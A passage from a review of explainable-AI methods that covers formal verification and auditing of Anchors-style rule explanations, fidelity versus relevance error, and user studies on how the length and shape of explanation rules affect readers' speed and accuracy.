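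The solver's corrected rule is "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs, a tail". These six conditions keep the other six classes at their lowest scores, which are all below the lowest possible score for reptiles. The label therefore can't change, even though the rule omits venom, the only feature that affects the reptile score.

Ignatiev and colleagues then checked the rule for every distinct case in five datasets, using models made of 50 small trees per class. The last two columns give the average lengths of the Anchors rules and of the rules the solver had corrected or shortened.

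| Dataset | Cases | Anchors rules without a counterexample | Conditions, Anchors | Conditions, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 5,579 | 19.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Online loans | 4,414 | 97.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Rearrest, North Carolina | 3,696 | 0.6% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Rearrest, COMPAS | 778 | 15.6% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Checking a rule took 0.05 to 1.3 seconds on average, so there is little reason to skip the check for models of this size. The loan model seems to be an easy case, since even its exact rules need only 1.4 conditions on average. For German credit, the exact rules are four times as long as the Anchors rules, so much of the Anchors rules' apparent simplicity came from leaving out exceptions.

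These figures make Anchors look worse than it is, because a single counterexample fails a rule, even one with a fidelity of 99.9%, and Anchors is only designed to reach 95%. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, defends the strict test on the grounds that Ribeiro and colleagues describe an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features don't matter. That is a fair objection to the description, but the formal definition of an anchor allows errors.

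Measuring how often the rules fail requires counting the exceptions. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues translated small neural networks into logical formulas and used a program to estimate how many inputs satisfy a formula. They then calculated a rule's fidelity as the ratio of two such counts. They found the rules fairly accurate on some datasets and rather inaccurate on others.

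Their counts are approximate. The program guarantees each count only to within a factor of 1.8, with 80% confidence, so the ratio of two counts could in principle be off by a factor of more than three. In practice, errors were typically around 4%. Narodytska and colleagues note that ordinary random sampling works just as well when every combination of feature values has equal weight. Counting becomes useful when the inputs must meet further constraints, such as being close to a given case.

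The more serious objection is that solvers also count impossible inputs. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, extracted relations such as "husbands are married" from the data and had the solver ignore inputs that break them. This can considerably raise the share of Anchors rules that hold. It also shortens exact rules: the average length of the shortest exact rule for a case fell from 5.0 conditions to 2.8 for tree models of the census data, and from 6.0 to 4.0 for the North Carolina data.

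The relations held for about 99% of new cases, so a rule that depends on them is no longer strictly guaranteed. Yu and colleagues suggest showing the reader which relations a rule relies on. Marques-Silva accepts that this correction makes the results for Anchors less negative, but still considers such methods unsuitable where trust matters.

### Auditing from outside

Many people who receive explanations can't inspect the model or query it freely. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who gets only a random sample of cases, with the model's label and the provider's explanation for each. Job applicants who pool their rejection letters would be in roughly this position.

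In this framework, a local explanation consists of a region around the case and a simple classifier that should match the model there. For an Anchors box, the simple classifier gives every input the same label. For gradient-based methods, which measure how the model's output responds to small changes in each feature, the region is a small ball and the simple classifier separates the labels with a flat boundary. The local loss is the share of inputs in the region on which the model and the simple classifier disagree. For a box with one label, this loss is 100% minus the fidelity.

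The auditor wants to estimate how many cases have a local loss above some threshold. Let λ be the coverage of the smallest region that the provider uses, and ε the error the auditor tolerates. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditing method and almost any distribution of inputs, there is a model with box-shaped explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the number of cases n satisfies

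n ≤ c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where c₀ and c₁ are constants. The proof uses c₁ = 8. With a tolerance of 0.01, making the smallest region ten times smaller therefore multiplies the limit on n by about 8.3. As the tolerance approaches zero, the number of cases needed becomes inversely proportional to the region's coverage.

An auditor needs several cases in a region to judge it, and cannot make up for having only two or three per region by combining weak evidence from thousands of regions. The proof constructs models for which a few cases per region carry no information about how faithful the explanations are.

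This is a worst case, and other models may be easier to audit. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give a method that always works with enough data. It splits the cases into two groups and tests the explanations from one group on the other. The number of cases it needs also grows in proportion to 1/λ, so small regions are the main obstacle.

**Balls in many dimensions.** Regions tend to become tiny as the number of features grows. In an example from Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, all inputs lie on three nested spheres. The model gives the middle sphere one label and the other two the opposite label. For a case on the outer sphere, a large ball includes too much of the curved boundary for any flat boundary to match. Every ball therefore either has a local loss of at least one sixth or covers at most 3^(1−d) of inputs, where d is the number of features.

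The result also applies to balls with a single label, because the flat boundary may lie outside the ball. With ten features, a ball with a smaller loss covers at most one input in 19,683, so collecting 59 cases from inside the ball takes at least 1.2 million draws on average. With 30 features, it takes about four quadrillion draws.

In many dimensions, boxes can be just as hard to audit. With ten evenly spread features, the largest box for the sum classifier covers one input in ten billion, so an auditor would need 590 billion draws. For the single-feature classifier, the best box covers half of all inputs however many other features there are, so 118 draws are enough.

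Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider Anchors rules auditable for tables with few features but not for images. For images, Anchors measures coverage by pasting part of the picture being explained onto other pictures, and hardly any real photograph would fall in a region defined this way.

An auditor who can choose inputs and query the model can test a region of any size with 59 queries, if there is a realistic way to generate inputs inside it. An auditor with access to the model's internals can instead run a solver or ask for a certified region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that only a third party with more access can do this job, but leave open exactly how much it needs. They also regard the test as a minimum requirement, because an explanation can match the model within its region and still mislead people in other ways.

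### Accurate on average, wrong for the reader

Weighted sums need an extra check, because their accuracy is often an average over inputs that the reader doesn't care about. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) distinguish two kinds of error. Fidelity error is the average difference between the weighted sum and the model's output over a whole neighbourhood of the case. Relevance error measures how much the model's output for the case differs from its output for other inputs, counting only those with the same weighted sum. A reader would apply the explanation to these inputs, expecting equal scores to get equal decisions. The fidelity of a rule region corresponds to relevance error, despite the names, because it counts only inputs that satisfy the rule.

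Suppose a bank explains an approval by saying that the applicant has low debt. Half of the neighbourhood has low debt, and the model approves 90% of them. The other half has high debt, and the model refuses them all. The explanation is wrong about only 5% of the neighbourhood, but about 10% of the people with low debt, who are the people it is meant for.

The gap can be larger when the explanation uses more features. Koriche and colleagues work with yes/no features and create the neighbourhood by changing each feature of the case independently, with a probability that falls as a parameter σ rises. If k features have weights, the chance that all of them keep their values is (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k), and every such input has the same weighted sum as the case. In the worst case, all of the error falls on inputs with that sum. This gives the limit

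relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error

With five features, the factor is 32 when σ is 0, the widest neighbourhood, where all inputs are equally likely. It falls to 4.8 when σ is 1 and to 1.3 when σ is 3. A fidelity error of 1% could therefore accompany a relevance error of up to 32% when σ is 0, but only 1.3% when σ is 3. A small relevance error doesn't limit the fidelity error in this way, so an explanation can be right about the reader's group and badly wrong about everyone else.

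The limit holds only if the weighted sum reproduces the model's output for the case being explained. Koriche and colleagues' two methods guarantee this, but LIME doesn't. In their experiments, LIME sometimes had the lower fidelity error, while their methods consistently had the lower relevance error. Choosing explanations by fidelity error would therefore sometimes have meant choosing the one with the higher relevance error, which is worse for the reader.

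Measured fidelity also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) measured how well LIME matched a model inside balls of different sizes around a case. In their two-feature example, the match was clearly worse in small balls than in large ones. LIME samples from the whole range of the data and gives nearby samples more weight, but features that matter overall can still hide those that matter near the case.

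Their alternative finds the nearest input with another label, then samples around that point on the boundary. They scored both methods in balls whose radius was 5% of the distance from the case to the farthest input in the data. On their score, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | LIME | Sampling at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.85 |
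| Online news | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Giving nearby samples even more weight in LIME narrowed this gap only slightly. Laugel and colleagues spread their test inputs evenly within each ball, so the scores don't measure how well either method does on real borrowers or tennis matches.

### Comparing shapes on equal terms

A comparison between shapes is fair only if each is tested on the same data distribution. Dasgupta and colleagues divided the census data into two populations, the first with a much larger share of low earners. Anchors had the highest consistency of four explainers in the first population, at 93%. SHAP, a method that scores each feature's contribution to the output, had the highest in the second, at 89%.

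Coverage and length must also be held fixed. An applicant on the loan sheet earns 20,000 and owes 40,000. Inputs are spread evenly across the sheet. The table gives the highest fidelity each kind of rule can reach for this applicant at two levels of coverage. The disc must stay inside the sheet, whose axes are drawn to the same length.

| Rule | Numbers stated | Fidelity at 25% coverage | Fidelity at 50% coverage |
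|---|---|---|---|
| Box with one limit | 1 | 87.5% | 75% |
| Box with two limits | 2 | 100% | 83% |
| Disc | 3 | 100% | 72% |
| Half-space | 1 or 2 | 100% | 100% |

A box at 25% coverage matches the 100% fidelity of a half-space at 50% coverage only because the box covers half as many applicants. At 25% coverage, a disc has higher fidelity than a box with one limit, but the same fidelity as a box with two. The two-limit box and the half-space also have the same fidelity at that coverage, and each takes two numbers to describe, so the choice between them depends on which one the applicant can use.

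## How rule length affects what readers can do

Longer rules take more reading. To find out how much more, and whether readers also make more mistakes, researchers have timed people working with explanations of different lengths and marked their answers. Most of these explanations were whole sets of rules or decision trees, so "longer" could mean more rules to search through or more conditions within one rule. Someone who receives a single box has only one rule to read, but may have to check every condition in it.

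### Rules about aliens

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, ran six experiments on sets of if-then rules, which they wrote by hand so that they could change one property at a time. The rules were about aliens, so nobody could answer from general knowledge, and every question concerned a new alien. A supposed AI system recommended food to the aliens in three experiments and medicines in the other three. Each line of a rule set linked some facts about an alien, such as rainy weather and a grumpy mood, to the kinds of food or medicine that would suit it.

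Participants did three tasks:

- **Simulation:** choose a food or medicine that would satisfy the alien, given the rules and the facts.
- **Verification:** judge whether a given recommendation agrees with the rules.
- **Counterfactual:** judge whether the alien's satisfaction with a recommendation would change if one fact changed.

The researchers recruited 150 people for each experiment through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to put accuracy before speed. They excluded people who made mistakes in both sets of practice questions, so the results describe people who could already follow a rule set. They also excluded a few who took more than five minutes over a single question. These exclusions left 52 to 70 people per experiment, or 367 of the original 900.

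One pair of experiments varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10) and the number of output terms (2 or 5), the kinds of food or medicine named at the end of each line. Another pair varied how often the relevant facts appeared in the rules.

The remaining pair varied the number of new concepts (1, 3 or 5). A concept is a combination of facts that the reader has to work out before applying a rule. An earlier study by the same group, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), gives the example of "windy", which means that the alien is checking the news or coughing. A rule set can define "windy" on its own line or spell out "checking the news or coughing" wherever the concept is needed.

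The table shows how many seconds each change added to a correct answer, averaged over the three tasks.

| Change | Food | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more output term in each line | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Naming the concepts instead of spelling them out | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more appearance of each fact | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The effects of concepts and of naming them were statistically reliable in both domains, but the effect of repeated facts was not reliable in either. Judging by the p-values, the effects of lines and output terms pass the correction for multiple tests only for medicines, but the paper's text attributes them to food.

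None of these changes had a reliable effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because participants slowed down to avoid mistakes. In pilot studies, people who had to answer quickly or within a time limit were much less accurate. A reader in a hurry could therefore make more errors where the table shows longer response times.

The type of question mattered more than the length of the rule. Lengthening a rule from two lines to ten added eight or nine seconds, while in the same experiments a counterfactual question took 14 to 21 seconds longer than a simulation question. Counterfactual questions also cut the odds of a correct answer to about a fifth of those for simulation questions about food, and to about a quarter for medicines. Someone who was right 95% of the time on simulation questions would be right about 80% of the time on counterfactual ones. If readers mainly want to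 know what to change, shortening the rule is unlikely to make up for this.

### Lines, terms and concepts

The one second that each line added is probably too low an estimate for a condition in a box. Most lines didn't apply to the alien in question, and the input facts were in blue, so participants could skim past those lines. They had to read the output terms in full, just as a reader has to read every condition of a box, so the output terms seem the better comparison, which suggests about two seconds per condition. This is still a rough guess, because participants had to look up which foods count as grains, for example, whereas a condition in a box may need only a comparison of two numbers.

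The result on naming surprised the researchers, who had expected definitions to save time. Part of the delay comes from the extra lines. The named versions had three more lines on average, which at about a second each would explain three or four of the 8 to 13 seconds. Readers may have spent the rest going back and forth between a definition and the rule that uses it. Each named concept appeared only twice in the rules, so a definition might still save time in a longer document that uses it many times.

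The time each extra line adds also varies between studies. Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 people, kept 452 and tested only verification. Each extra line added 3.8 seconds for food and 3.3 seconds for medicines, about three times as long as in the later study. The later study's figures also include simulation questions, which people answered faster, but this may not explain the whole difference.

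In the earlier study, accuracy fell as rule sets got longer and rose as they introduced more concepts, though both effects were reliable only for medicines. The researchers suggest that harder material sometimes makes people read more carefully. The later study didn't reproduce either effect, so neither is a good basis for choosing a rule.

### Following one path through a tree

Decision trees give more direct evidence about the length of a single rule, because each path to a leaf is a rule. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) varied path length separately from tree size. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as birds and fish. The participants were 69 computing students and researchers. All of them answered the classification questions, and 52 also completed the other tasks.

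| Task | Average seconds | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 17.8 | 97.6% |
| Say which features would have to change, stay or not matter for another class | 27.3 | 87.7% |
| Check a general statement against the tree | 15.9 | 96.0% |
| Find an unusual property of a class | 25.9 | 72.8% |

Paths had up to seven steps. Readers took significantly longer to classify with longer paths in 13 of 18 comparisons, but path length had no effect on their accuracy. In the other three tasks, accuracy tended to fall as paths got longer, but not significantly. The number of leaves mattered less than path length, though this difference was smaller in tasks that required reading more of the tree. The number of conditions in a single rule is therefore a better guide to the effort of reading it than the size of the model it came from.

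Identifying which features would have to change is a counterfactual task, and people again found it harder than predicting a label. The times exaggerate the difference, because this task took one click for every step on the path, while classifying an animal took a single click. Participants also made five times as many errors on it, which the extra clicks don't explain.

Wording can matter more than length. Readers took longer and made more errors when checking a negative statement than a positive one, and negation had a larger effect than a longer path or more leaves. Piltaver and colleagues recommend avoiding negation wherever possible. The Anchors rule for the pit viper, "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins", has only four conditions, but all are negative, so it may be harder to use than its length suggests.

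Experience also made a large difference. Data-mining experts answered 96% of the counterfactual questions correctly, compared with 83% for students. On questions that required finding an unusual property, experts scored 89% and students 64%. The students had taken at least an introductory data-mining course, so a typical loan applicant might well do worse.

These results cover only short rules, with at most seven conditions. That is more than most Anchors rules have, but the exact rules for the German credit data averaged nine, and the inflated explanations for the sonar data had up to 72. Accuracy may not stay at 98% for rules that long.

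### Rules that depend on other rules

A short rule can still take a lot of work if the reader has to combine it with others. Lage and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people described a model's decision boundaries faster and more accurately from a rule set than from a rule list. Each rule in a set applies on its own, whereas a rule in a list applies only if none of the rules above it does. In the experiment, 47 students from a data-mining course each saw one of two models for diagnosing diseases, answered ten true/false questions and described two diseases in their own words.

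| | Rule set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 12 | 11 |
| Conditions to consider for the average rule | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| Correct true/false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Seconds per true/false answer | 28 | 36 |
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Seconds per correct description | 113 | 397 |

The figure of 8.5 conditions includes those of all the earlier rules in the list. If the rules were about equally long, each had about 1.4 conditions of its own. The whole list would then have fewer than half as many conditions as the set, yet the list was much harder to use. A common mistake was to describe a rule without excluding the cases that earlier rules had dealt with. The list also left out two of the six diseases, so its format may not explain the whole gap.

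In the true/false questions, participants read a few facts about a patient and decided whether these were enough to be sure of a diagnosis. The reader of a rule region has to make a similar judgement. A bank that takes its explanations from an ordered list of rules should therefore write out each rule in full, including the exceptions, even though this makes the rule longer.

Decision tables also spare readers from combining rules when every case matches exactly one entry, because the reader only has to find that entry. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared such tables with other formats, including trees and rules. According to Piltaver and colleagues, business students with no experience of these formats classified cases, checked statements and judged whether two models were equivalent, and they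 did best with the tables. Layout can therefore change performance even when the underlying conditions are similar.

*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) reports that people answered fastest and most accurately with its own rule sets, which were simpler and used fewer features than competing ones. This finding fits the other results, but it doesn't separate the effect of length from that of the new format.

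### More features in a formula

Length clearly affected performance when readers had to do arithmetic. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), people predicted New York apartment prices with the help of a model that calculates a weighted sum. The two-feature version multiplied the number of bathrooms by $350,000, added $1,000 per square foot and subtracted $260,000. The other version used eight features. Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only the features and the predicted price.

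Everyone first studied ten apartments and the model's predictions for them, then guessed what the model would predict for new ones. The two versions gave the same predictions for these apartments after rounding, so any difference between groups came from how the researchers presented the model. The first experiment had 1,250 participants and the second had 750, and each included a group that saw no model.

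People who saw the two-feature formula made the smallest errors in guessing the predictions. Judging by the reported test statistics, their advantage over the other groups was about 0.9 standard deviations in the first experiment and 1.0 in the second, which is large. People who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, behind even those who saw no formula. The researchers hadn't planned this last comparison, but the result was the same in both experiments. They suspect information overload. People without a formula had to rely on the ten examples, which may be easier than adding up eight products.

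Understanding the formula better didn't lead people to use the model better. People who saw the two-feature formula followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula, although following those predictions would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's price for it was far too high. People who saw a formula corrected this mistake less than people who didn't. In a later experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when the researchers pointed out which apartments were unusual. So even a short formula can distract readers from a problem they might otherwise have noticed.

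### Why length affects time more often than accuracy

These studies report different effects on accuracy partly because some tasks left more room for error than others. In the alien experiments, participants had passed a practice test and could take as long as they needed. In the tree experiment, nearly all the classifications were correct, so any effect of path length on accuracy would have been hard to detect. When people estimate a price, a small arithmetic error makes the estimate worse, but a similar error may not change a yes/no answer.

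Prior knowledge can also hide the effect of an explanation. Most people know that a fish has fins, so they can answer some questions about animals without following the tree closely. They can't do this when the questions are about what imaginary aliens eat. A study on familiar material may therefore make long rules look easier than they would be for an unfamiliar model. But borrowers know their own income and debts, so the alien experiments may overstate the effort of reading a rule about loans.

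### What this suggests for boxes, balls and half-spaces

The effects of shape can only be inferred, because the figures come from tasks about menus, medicines, animals and apartments. The evidence suggests that adding a condition to a short box slows the reader by a few seconds and causes few mistakes. A distance or a weighted sum may act more like a new concept, because the reader has to work it out before applying the rule.

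In the alien experiments, a concept took readers about as long as two and a half to four output terms. By that measure, "income below 50,000 and debt above 25,000" would be quicker to apply than "debt above half of income", even though the second rule, a half-space, has only one condition.

Six seconds is probably too low an estimate for most balls and half-spaces. The aliens' concepts required only a few yes/no checks, while a half-space or ball with ten features can take 20 or 30 steps of arithmetic. The apartment experiments also suggest that effort depends on how many features the sum contains.

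A sum may be much easier to understand if readers already know it. Many borrowers understand what it means to owe more than half a year's income, and a bank could do the calculation for them, so that they only have to compare two numbers: "Your debt is 75% of your income, and the limit is 50%." They would still have to recalculate the percentage to find out whether a smaller loan or a higher income would be enough.

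An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people a box, a ball or a half-space with two, five or ten features. The features should be invented, to rule out prior knowledge. Participants would decide whether new cases satisfy the rule, and then whether a given change would move a case in or out of the region. For every shape, half of the cases should lie inside the region, so that guessing works equally well for all shapes. Some cases should lie close to the edge, because readers can settle the others with a rough estimate. Results should be averaged separately for cases inside and outside the region, because someone checking a case against a box can stop at the first condition that fails.

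Half of the participants given a ball or half-space should see the distance or sum already calculated. If the arithmetic is the main burden, this should remove most of the difference in time and mistakes between those shapes and the box. If people still take longer or make more mistakes, the idea of combining features is what they find difficult. Repeating the test with a time limit would show whether people make more errors when they can't take the extra time.

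## How rule shape affects what readers can do

No published experiment seems to have compared what readers can do with a box and with a ball from the same classifier. Tests on readers are rare. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, cite a count in which only 7% of papers proposing a counterfactual method tested it on people. The evidence on shape is therefore indirect. Researchers have compared thresholds with weighted sums, ranges with single points, and rules with examples. Psychologists have also studied, without involving AI, how people learn categories with differently shaped boundaries.

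### Thresholds against weighted sums

A decision tree cuts the feature space into boxes and a linear model cuts it into two half-spaces, so comparing how people use them gives some evidence about the two shapes. Earlier comparisons disagreed about whether trees or linear models are easier to use. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suspected that the answer depends on the task and the data, so they varied both.

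They trained one neural network to judge wine quality and another to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, each from six features. They then approximated each network with a small decision tree and with a linear model, and chose test cases so that both approximations agreed with the network 90% of the time. Each of the 340 participants saw trees, the linear model's weights or a random mix of the two. Everyone did 40 simulation tasks with feedback and then 40 counterfactual tasks without it, for a total of more than 27,000 trials. In some trials the explanation was on the screen, and in others people had to remember it.

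The clearest differences between trees and weights were these:

| Task | Correct with trees | Correct with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, mushrooms, explanation shown | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Simulation, wine, from memory | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Counterfactual, wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

In the simulation tasks, guessing would score 50% and following the explanation perfectly would score 90%. Hiding the tree lowered people's scores by 11 to 15 percentage points, but hiding the weights made no reliable difference. The drop matters more for someone like a loan officer, who has to remember the rule from one case to the next, than for an applicant, who can reread a threshold in a letter.

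Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that trees did better on mushrooms because the mushroom labels depend less linearly on the features and the mushroom tree had slightly fewer leaves. Tree depth and the number of weights made no significant difference within either format.

The counterfactual scores are low partly because the explanations only approximated the network. People given trees made cautious changes, probably because they remembered the exact thresholds and moved a value just past one of them. The network's boundary was often somewhere else, so its label didn't change even if the reader had understood the tree's threshold perfectly.

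Before the main experiment, 24 students thought aloud while doing the same tasks. Bin Rawshan and colleagues identified seven reasoning strategies in what they said.

| Task | Explanation | What the reader does |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Weights | Multiplies the most important values by their weights and adds them up roughly |
| Simulation | Weights | Skips the arithmetic and goes by the sign of each weight and how high each value looks |
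| Simulation | Tree | Follows the path one threshold at a time |
| Counterfactual | Weights | Works out how far the total has to move and divides by one feature's weight |
| Counterfactual | Weights | Shifts an influential feature until the label ought to change |
| Counterfactual | Tree | Moves one value across a threshold, usually at the top or bottom of the path |
| Counterfactual | Either | Repeats a change from an earlier case |

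The researchers then built a computer model of a reader who chooses among these strategies by weighing accuracy against time, and fitted it to each participant. On the wine data, simulated readers who went by signs and rough size were right 73.3% of the time, while those who tried to calculate were right 48.1%, no better than guessing. On the mushroom data, where the numbers are easier to work with, calculating was more accurate, at 62.7% against 52.8%. These are estimates, since nobody observed which strategy each participant used, but the model's overall accuracy in the simulation tasks was usually within about two percentage points of people's.

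Many readers therefore probably treat a half-space as a list of directions, such as "more debt is bad, more income is good", rather than as a boundary. That works for cases far from the limit, but near the limit the directions conflict and readers can only decide by doing the arithmetic. One student made this point about totals close to zero.

A single box should be easier to remember than these trees, because it has no branches to follow. The participants were also a selected group, since another 300 people failed the comprehension questions and didn't take part.

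### Ranges against single points

A region of approvals tells a refused applicant how to get a loan, while a region of refusals doesn't, because an application outside it may still be refused. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues tested regions of approvals in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (2024), using a random forest that decides on loans from four features. Some participants read about a single application that the model would approve, for example one with an income of $854. Others read a range for each feature, such as an income between $412 and $1,013. The ranges form a box, and the method guarantees that the model approves every application inside it.

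Each of the 252 participants saw only one type of explanation and answered 12 questions about it. For some questions, they chose which of three changes was most likely to get an application approved. For others, they predicted the model's decision on a new application, or identified which feature of an approved application could get it rejected again if changed slightly.

| Measure | Maximum | Region | Point | Effect size |
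|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 12 | 9.24 | 5.46 | 0.47 |
| Self-rated understanding | 25 | 18.33 | 13.49 | 0.20 |
| Predictions made with high confidence | 4 | 2.17 | 1.31 | 0.15 |

The effect size is partial eta squared, the share of the variation in scores that the type of explanation accounts for after setting aside the other factors in the analysis. Values above 0.14 conventionally count as large. Readers given regions scored higher on all three kinds of question.

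Participants' comments help explain the gap. Of the 125 people who saw points, 45 said they judged new applications by whether they were close or similar to the point, and it was unclear how close was close enough. Of the 127 people who saw regions, only 14 reasoned this way, while 59 checked whether each value fell within its range and 42 talked about how much room a value had before it reached a limit.

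Part of the gap was unavoidable because a single point has no limits, so readers could not use one to work out which feature was nearest its limit. The experiment therefore supports telling readers how far a rule extends more than it supports using boxes in particular. A ball with a stated radius would also give them that information, though they would have to calculate a distance to use it.

Format mattered less. VanNostrand and colleagues presented each type as a table, as sentences or as marks on number lines, and found that format had no reliable effect on whether people answered correctly. People finished in an average of 6.0 minutes with number lines and 8.2 minutes with sentences.

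The regions that Röber and colleagues showed people were closer to balls. Every range had the same width, 10% of its feature's scaled range, which made each region a cube, like the balls that Ecertify finds. Readers saw the region as a list of ranges, so they never had to calculate a distance.

The 236 participants priced houses with the help of an AI that used ten features. They were split into four groups, which got no explanation, feature importance scores, a counterfactual point or counterfactual ranges. The counterfactuals described changes that would lower the AI's predicted price by 50,000. In the first 20 trials, participants saw the AI's prediction and any explanation, then estimated the true price. The table compares the errors of each group that got an explanation with those of the group that got none, in standard deviations of the transformed errors.

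| Explanation | Difference in error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges | −0.164 | below 0.05 |
| Point | −0.123 | 0.079 |
| Feature importance | −0.097 | 0.163 |

Röber and colleagues found that only ranges beat no explanation by a statistically significant margin. But ranges and points differed by only 0.04 standard deviations, and no type of explanation differed significantly from another, so their conclusion that ranges are superior goes further than their results.

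Estimating a house's true price is also a poor test of whether someone understands the AI. The next 20 trials tested this better, because people saw a new house without any explanation and guessed the AI's prediction. No group did significantly better than the others. In the last part, people with ranges let the AI decide more often than people without explanations did, but only when they could see all ten features. This shows a difference in how much people relied on the AI, which can increase without them understanding it better.

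The two experiments are fairly consistent if ranges help mainly while people can see them. VanNostrand and colleagues left the explanation on the screen while people answered, whereas Röber and colleagues removed it for the guessing task. People who used a decision tree also became less accurate once they had to remember it.

### Rules against examples

Past cases are the closest thing to a ball that researchers have tested against rules, but readers aren't told the radius. Suppose the bank tells an applicant that it also refused someone who earned 38,000 and owed 31,000. The applicant can't tell whether someone who earns 50,000 and owes the same amount is close enough to be refused too. Examples also come without a claim about fidelity, since a past case is an accurate record however the model treats similar cases.

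Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues compared rules with examples in *Evaluating XAI* (2021). Participants received simulated advice for managing diabetes. The rules stated the threshold behind a piece of advice, and the examples described an earlier situation in which similar advice had turned out right or wrong. People who saw rules were somewhat better at identifying which factor had determined the advice. Neither style helped people predict what the system would advise next, and both seemed to lead them to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

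Rules do help readers name the decisive factor, but the advantage is narrow because a rule states that factor outright. A later experiment with 280 people has the same weakness. It compared Anchors rules, LIME's weighted sums and counterfactuals by asking people to mark the features that an AI had used to predict obesity or reoffending. Only features named in the explanation counted as correct, so the task mostly tested whether people could pick them out again. For obesity, the median share of marked features that were correct was about 90% with rules, over 50% with weighted sums and 30% with counterfactuals, no better than with no explanation. A counterfactual names only what has to change, so readers could reasonably suppose that the AI had used other features as well.

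People also did about equally well with rules and with examples when they had to make decisions. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications. One group saw an Anchors rule with its fidelity and coverage. Another saw the three most similar past applications and the AI's decision on each, with the differing values highlighted. Other groups saw feature contributions, counterfactuals, the AI's prediction alone or no AI output. No type of explanation improved accuracy significantly in the main analysis.

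This result is weak evidence about comprehension, because everyone with AI help could see the AI's prediction and didn't have to work it out from the explanation. To do well, people had to notice the three in eight applications on which the AI was wrong, but even a perfectly faithful rule can explain a wrong prediction as well as a right one. Cau and Spano also cite an earlier experiment on stock trading, in which people followed a confident but mistaken AI more often when given examples than when given rules. If that holds elsewhere, it is a reason to be careful with balls presented as "cases like yours".

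Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced Anchors, provided the first evidence that people could use its rules. They asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict a model's output for new inputs, and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. When the students made a prediction, they were right more often with Anchors than with LIME, and they needed less time. Allowing "I don't know" suits inputs that the rule doesn't cover. Most later experiments force an answer, which may put box-shaped rules like these at a disadvantage.

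However, the study was small, and the students were not typical loan applicants. Later work was less favourable. According to *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, Hase and Bansal found that LIME improved people's objective understanding for tabular data, but neither Anchors nor prototypes improved it. Their test is one of the few to include thresholds, a weighted sum and examples, but the examples again had no radius.

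### Pictures of a region

When there are only two features, readers can use a picture to apply a rule of any shape without arithmetic. On the loan sheet, they only have to see whether a dot lies inside a rectangle, inside a disc or above a line.

People can read too much into drawings. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people four kinds of explanation, including a map of the decision surface, which colours each combination of two features by the model's output. For each explanation, people judged one statement that it supported and another that it neither supported nor ruled out. The maps and the feature importance charts were the easiest to understand, but people also read too much into them most often. People who made this mistake tended to be overconfident.

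A flat picture of a rule with more than two features has to leave some information out. For example, a disc drawn for income and debt might hold only for applicants of a certain age, and a reader who finds the picture clear may not think to check for other conditions. It would help to write the fixed values of the features not shown next to the drawing, and to mark the area outside the region "not covered" instead of colouring it as if it had the other label.

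### Boundaries that people can put into words

In category-learning experiments, the researcher chooses the boundary between two groups of items. Participants see the items one at a time, sort them into the groups and usually learn from feedback. A typical item is a striped disc whose stripes vary in width and tilt. If only width matters, the boundary runs parallel to an axis, like the side of a box, but it can be diagonal, like the edge of a half-space, if both features matter together.

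People can usually put a single-feature boundary into words, such as "wide stripes go in group A". Many can also learn to sort by a diagonal boundary, but they often can't explain how they do it. *Human Category Learning* (Ashby and Maddox, 2005) reviews this research.

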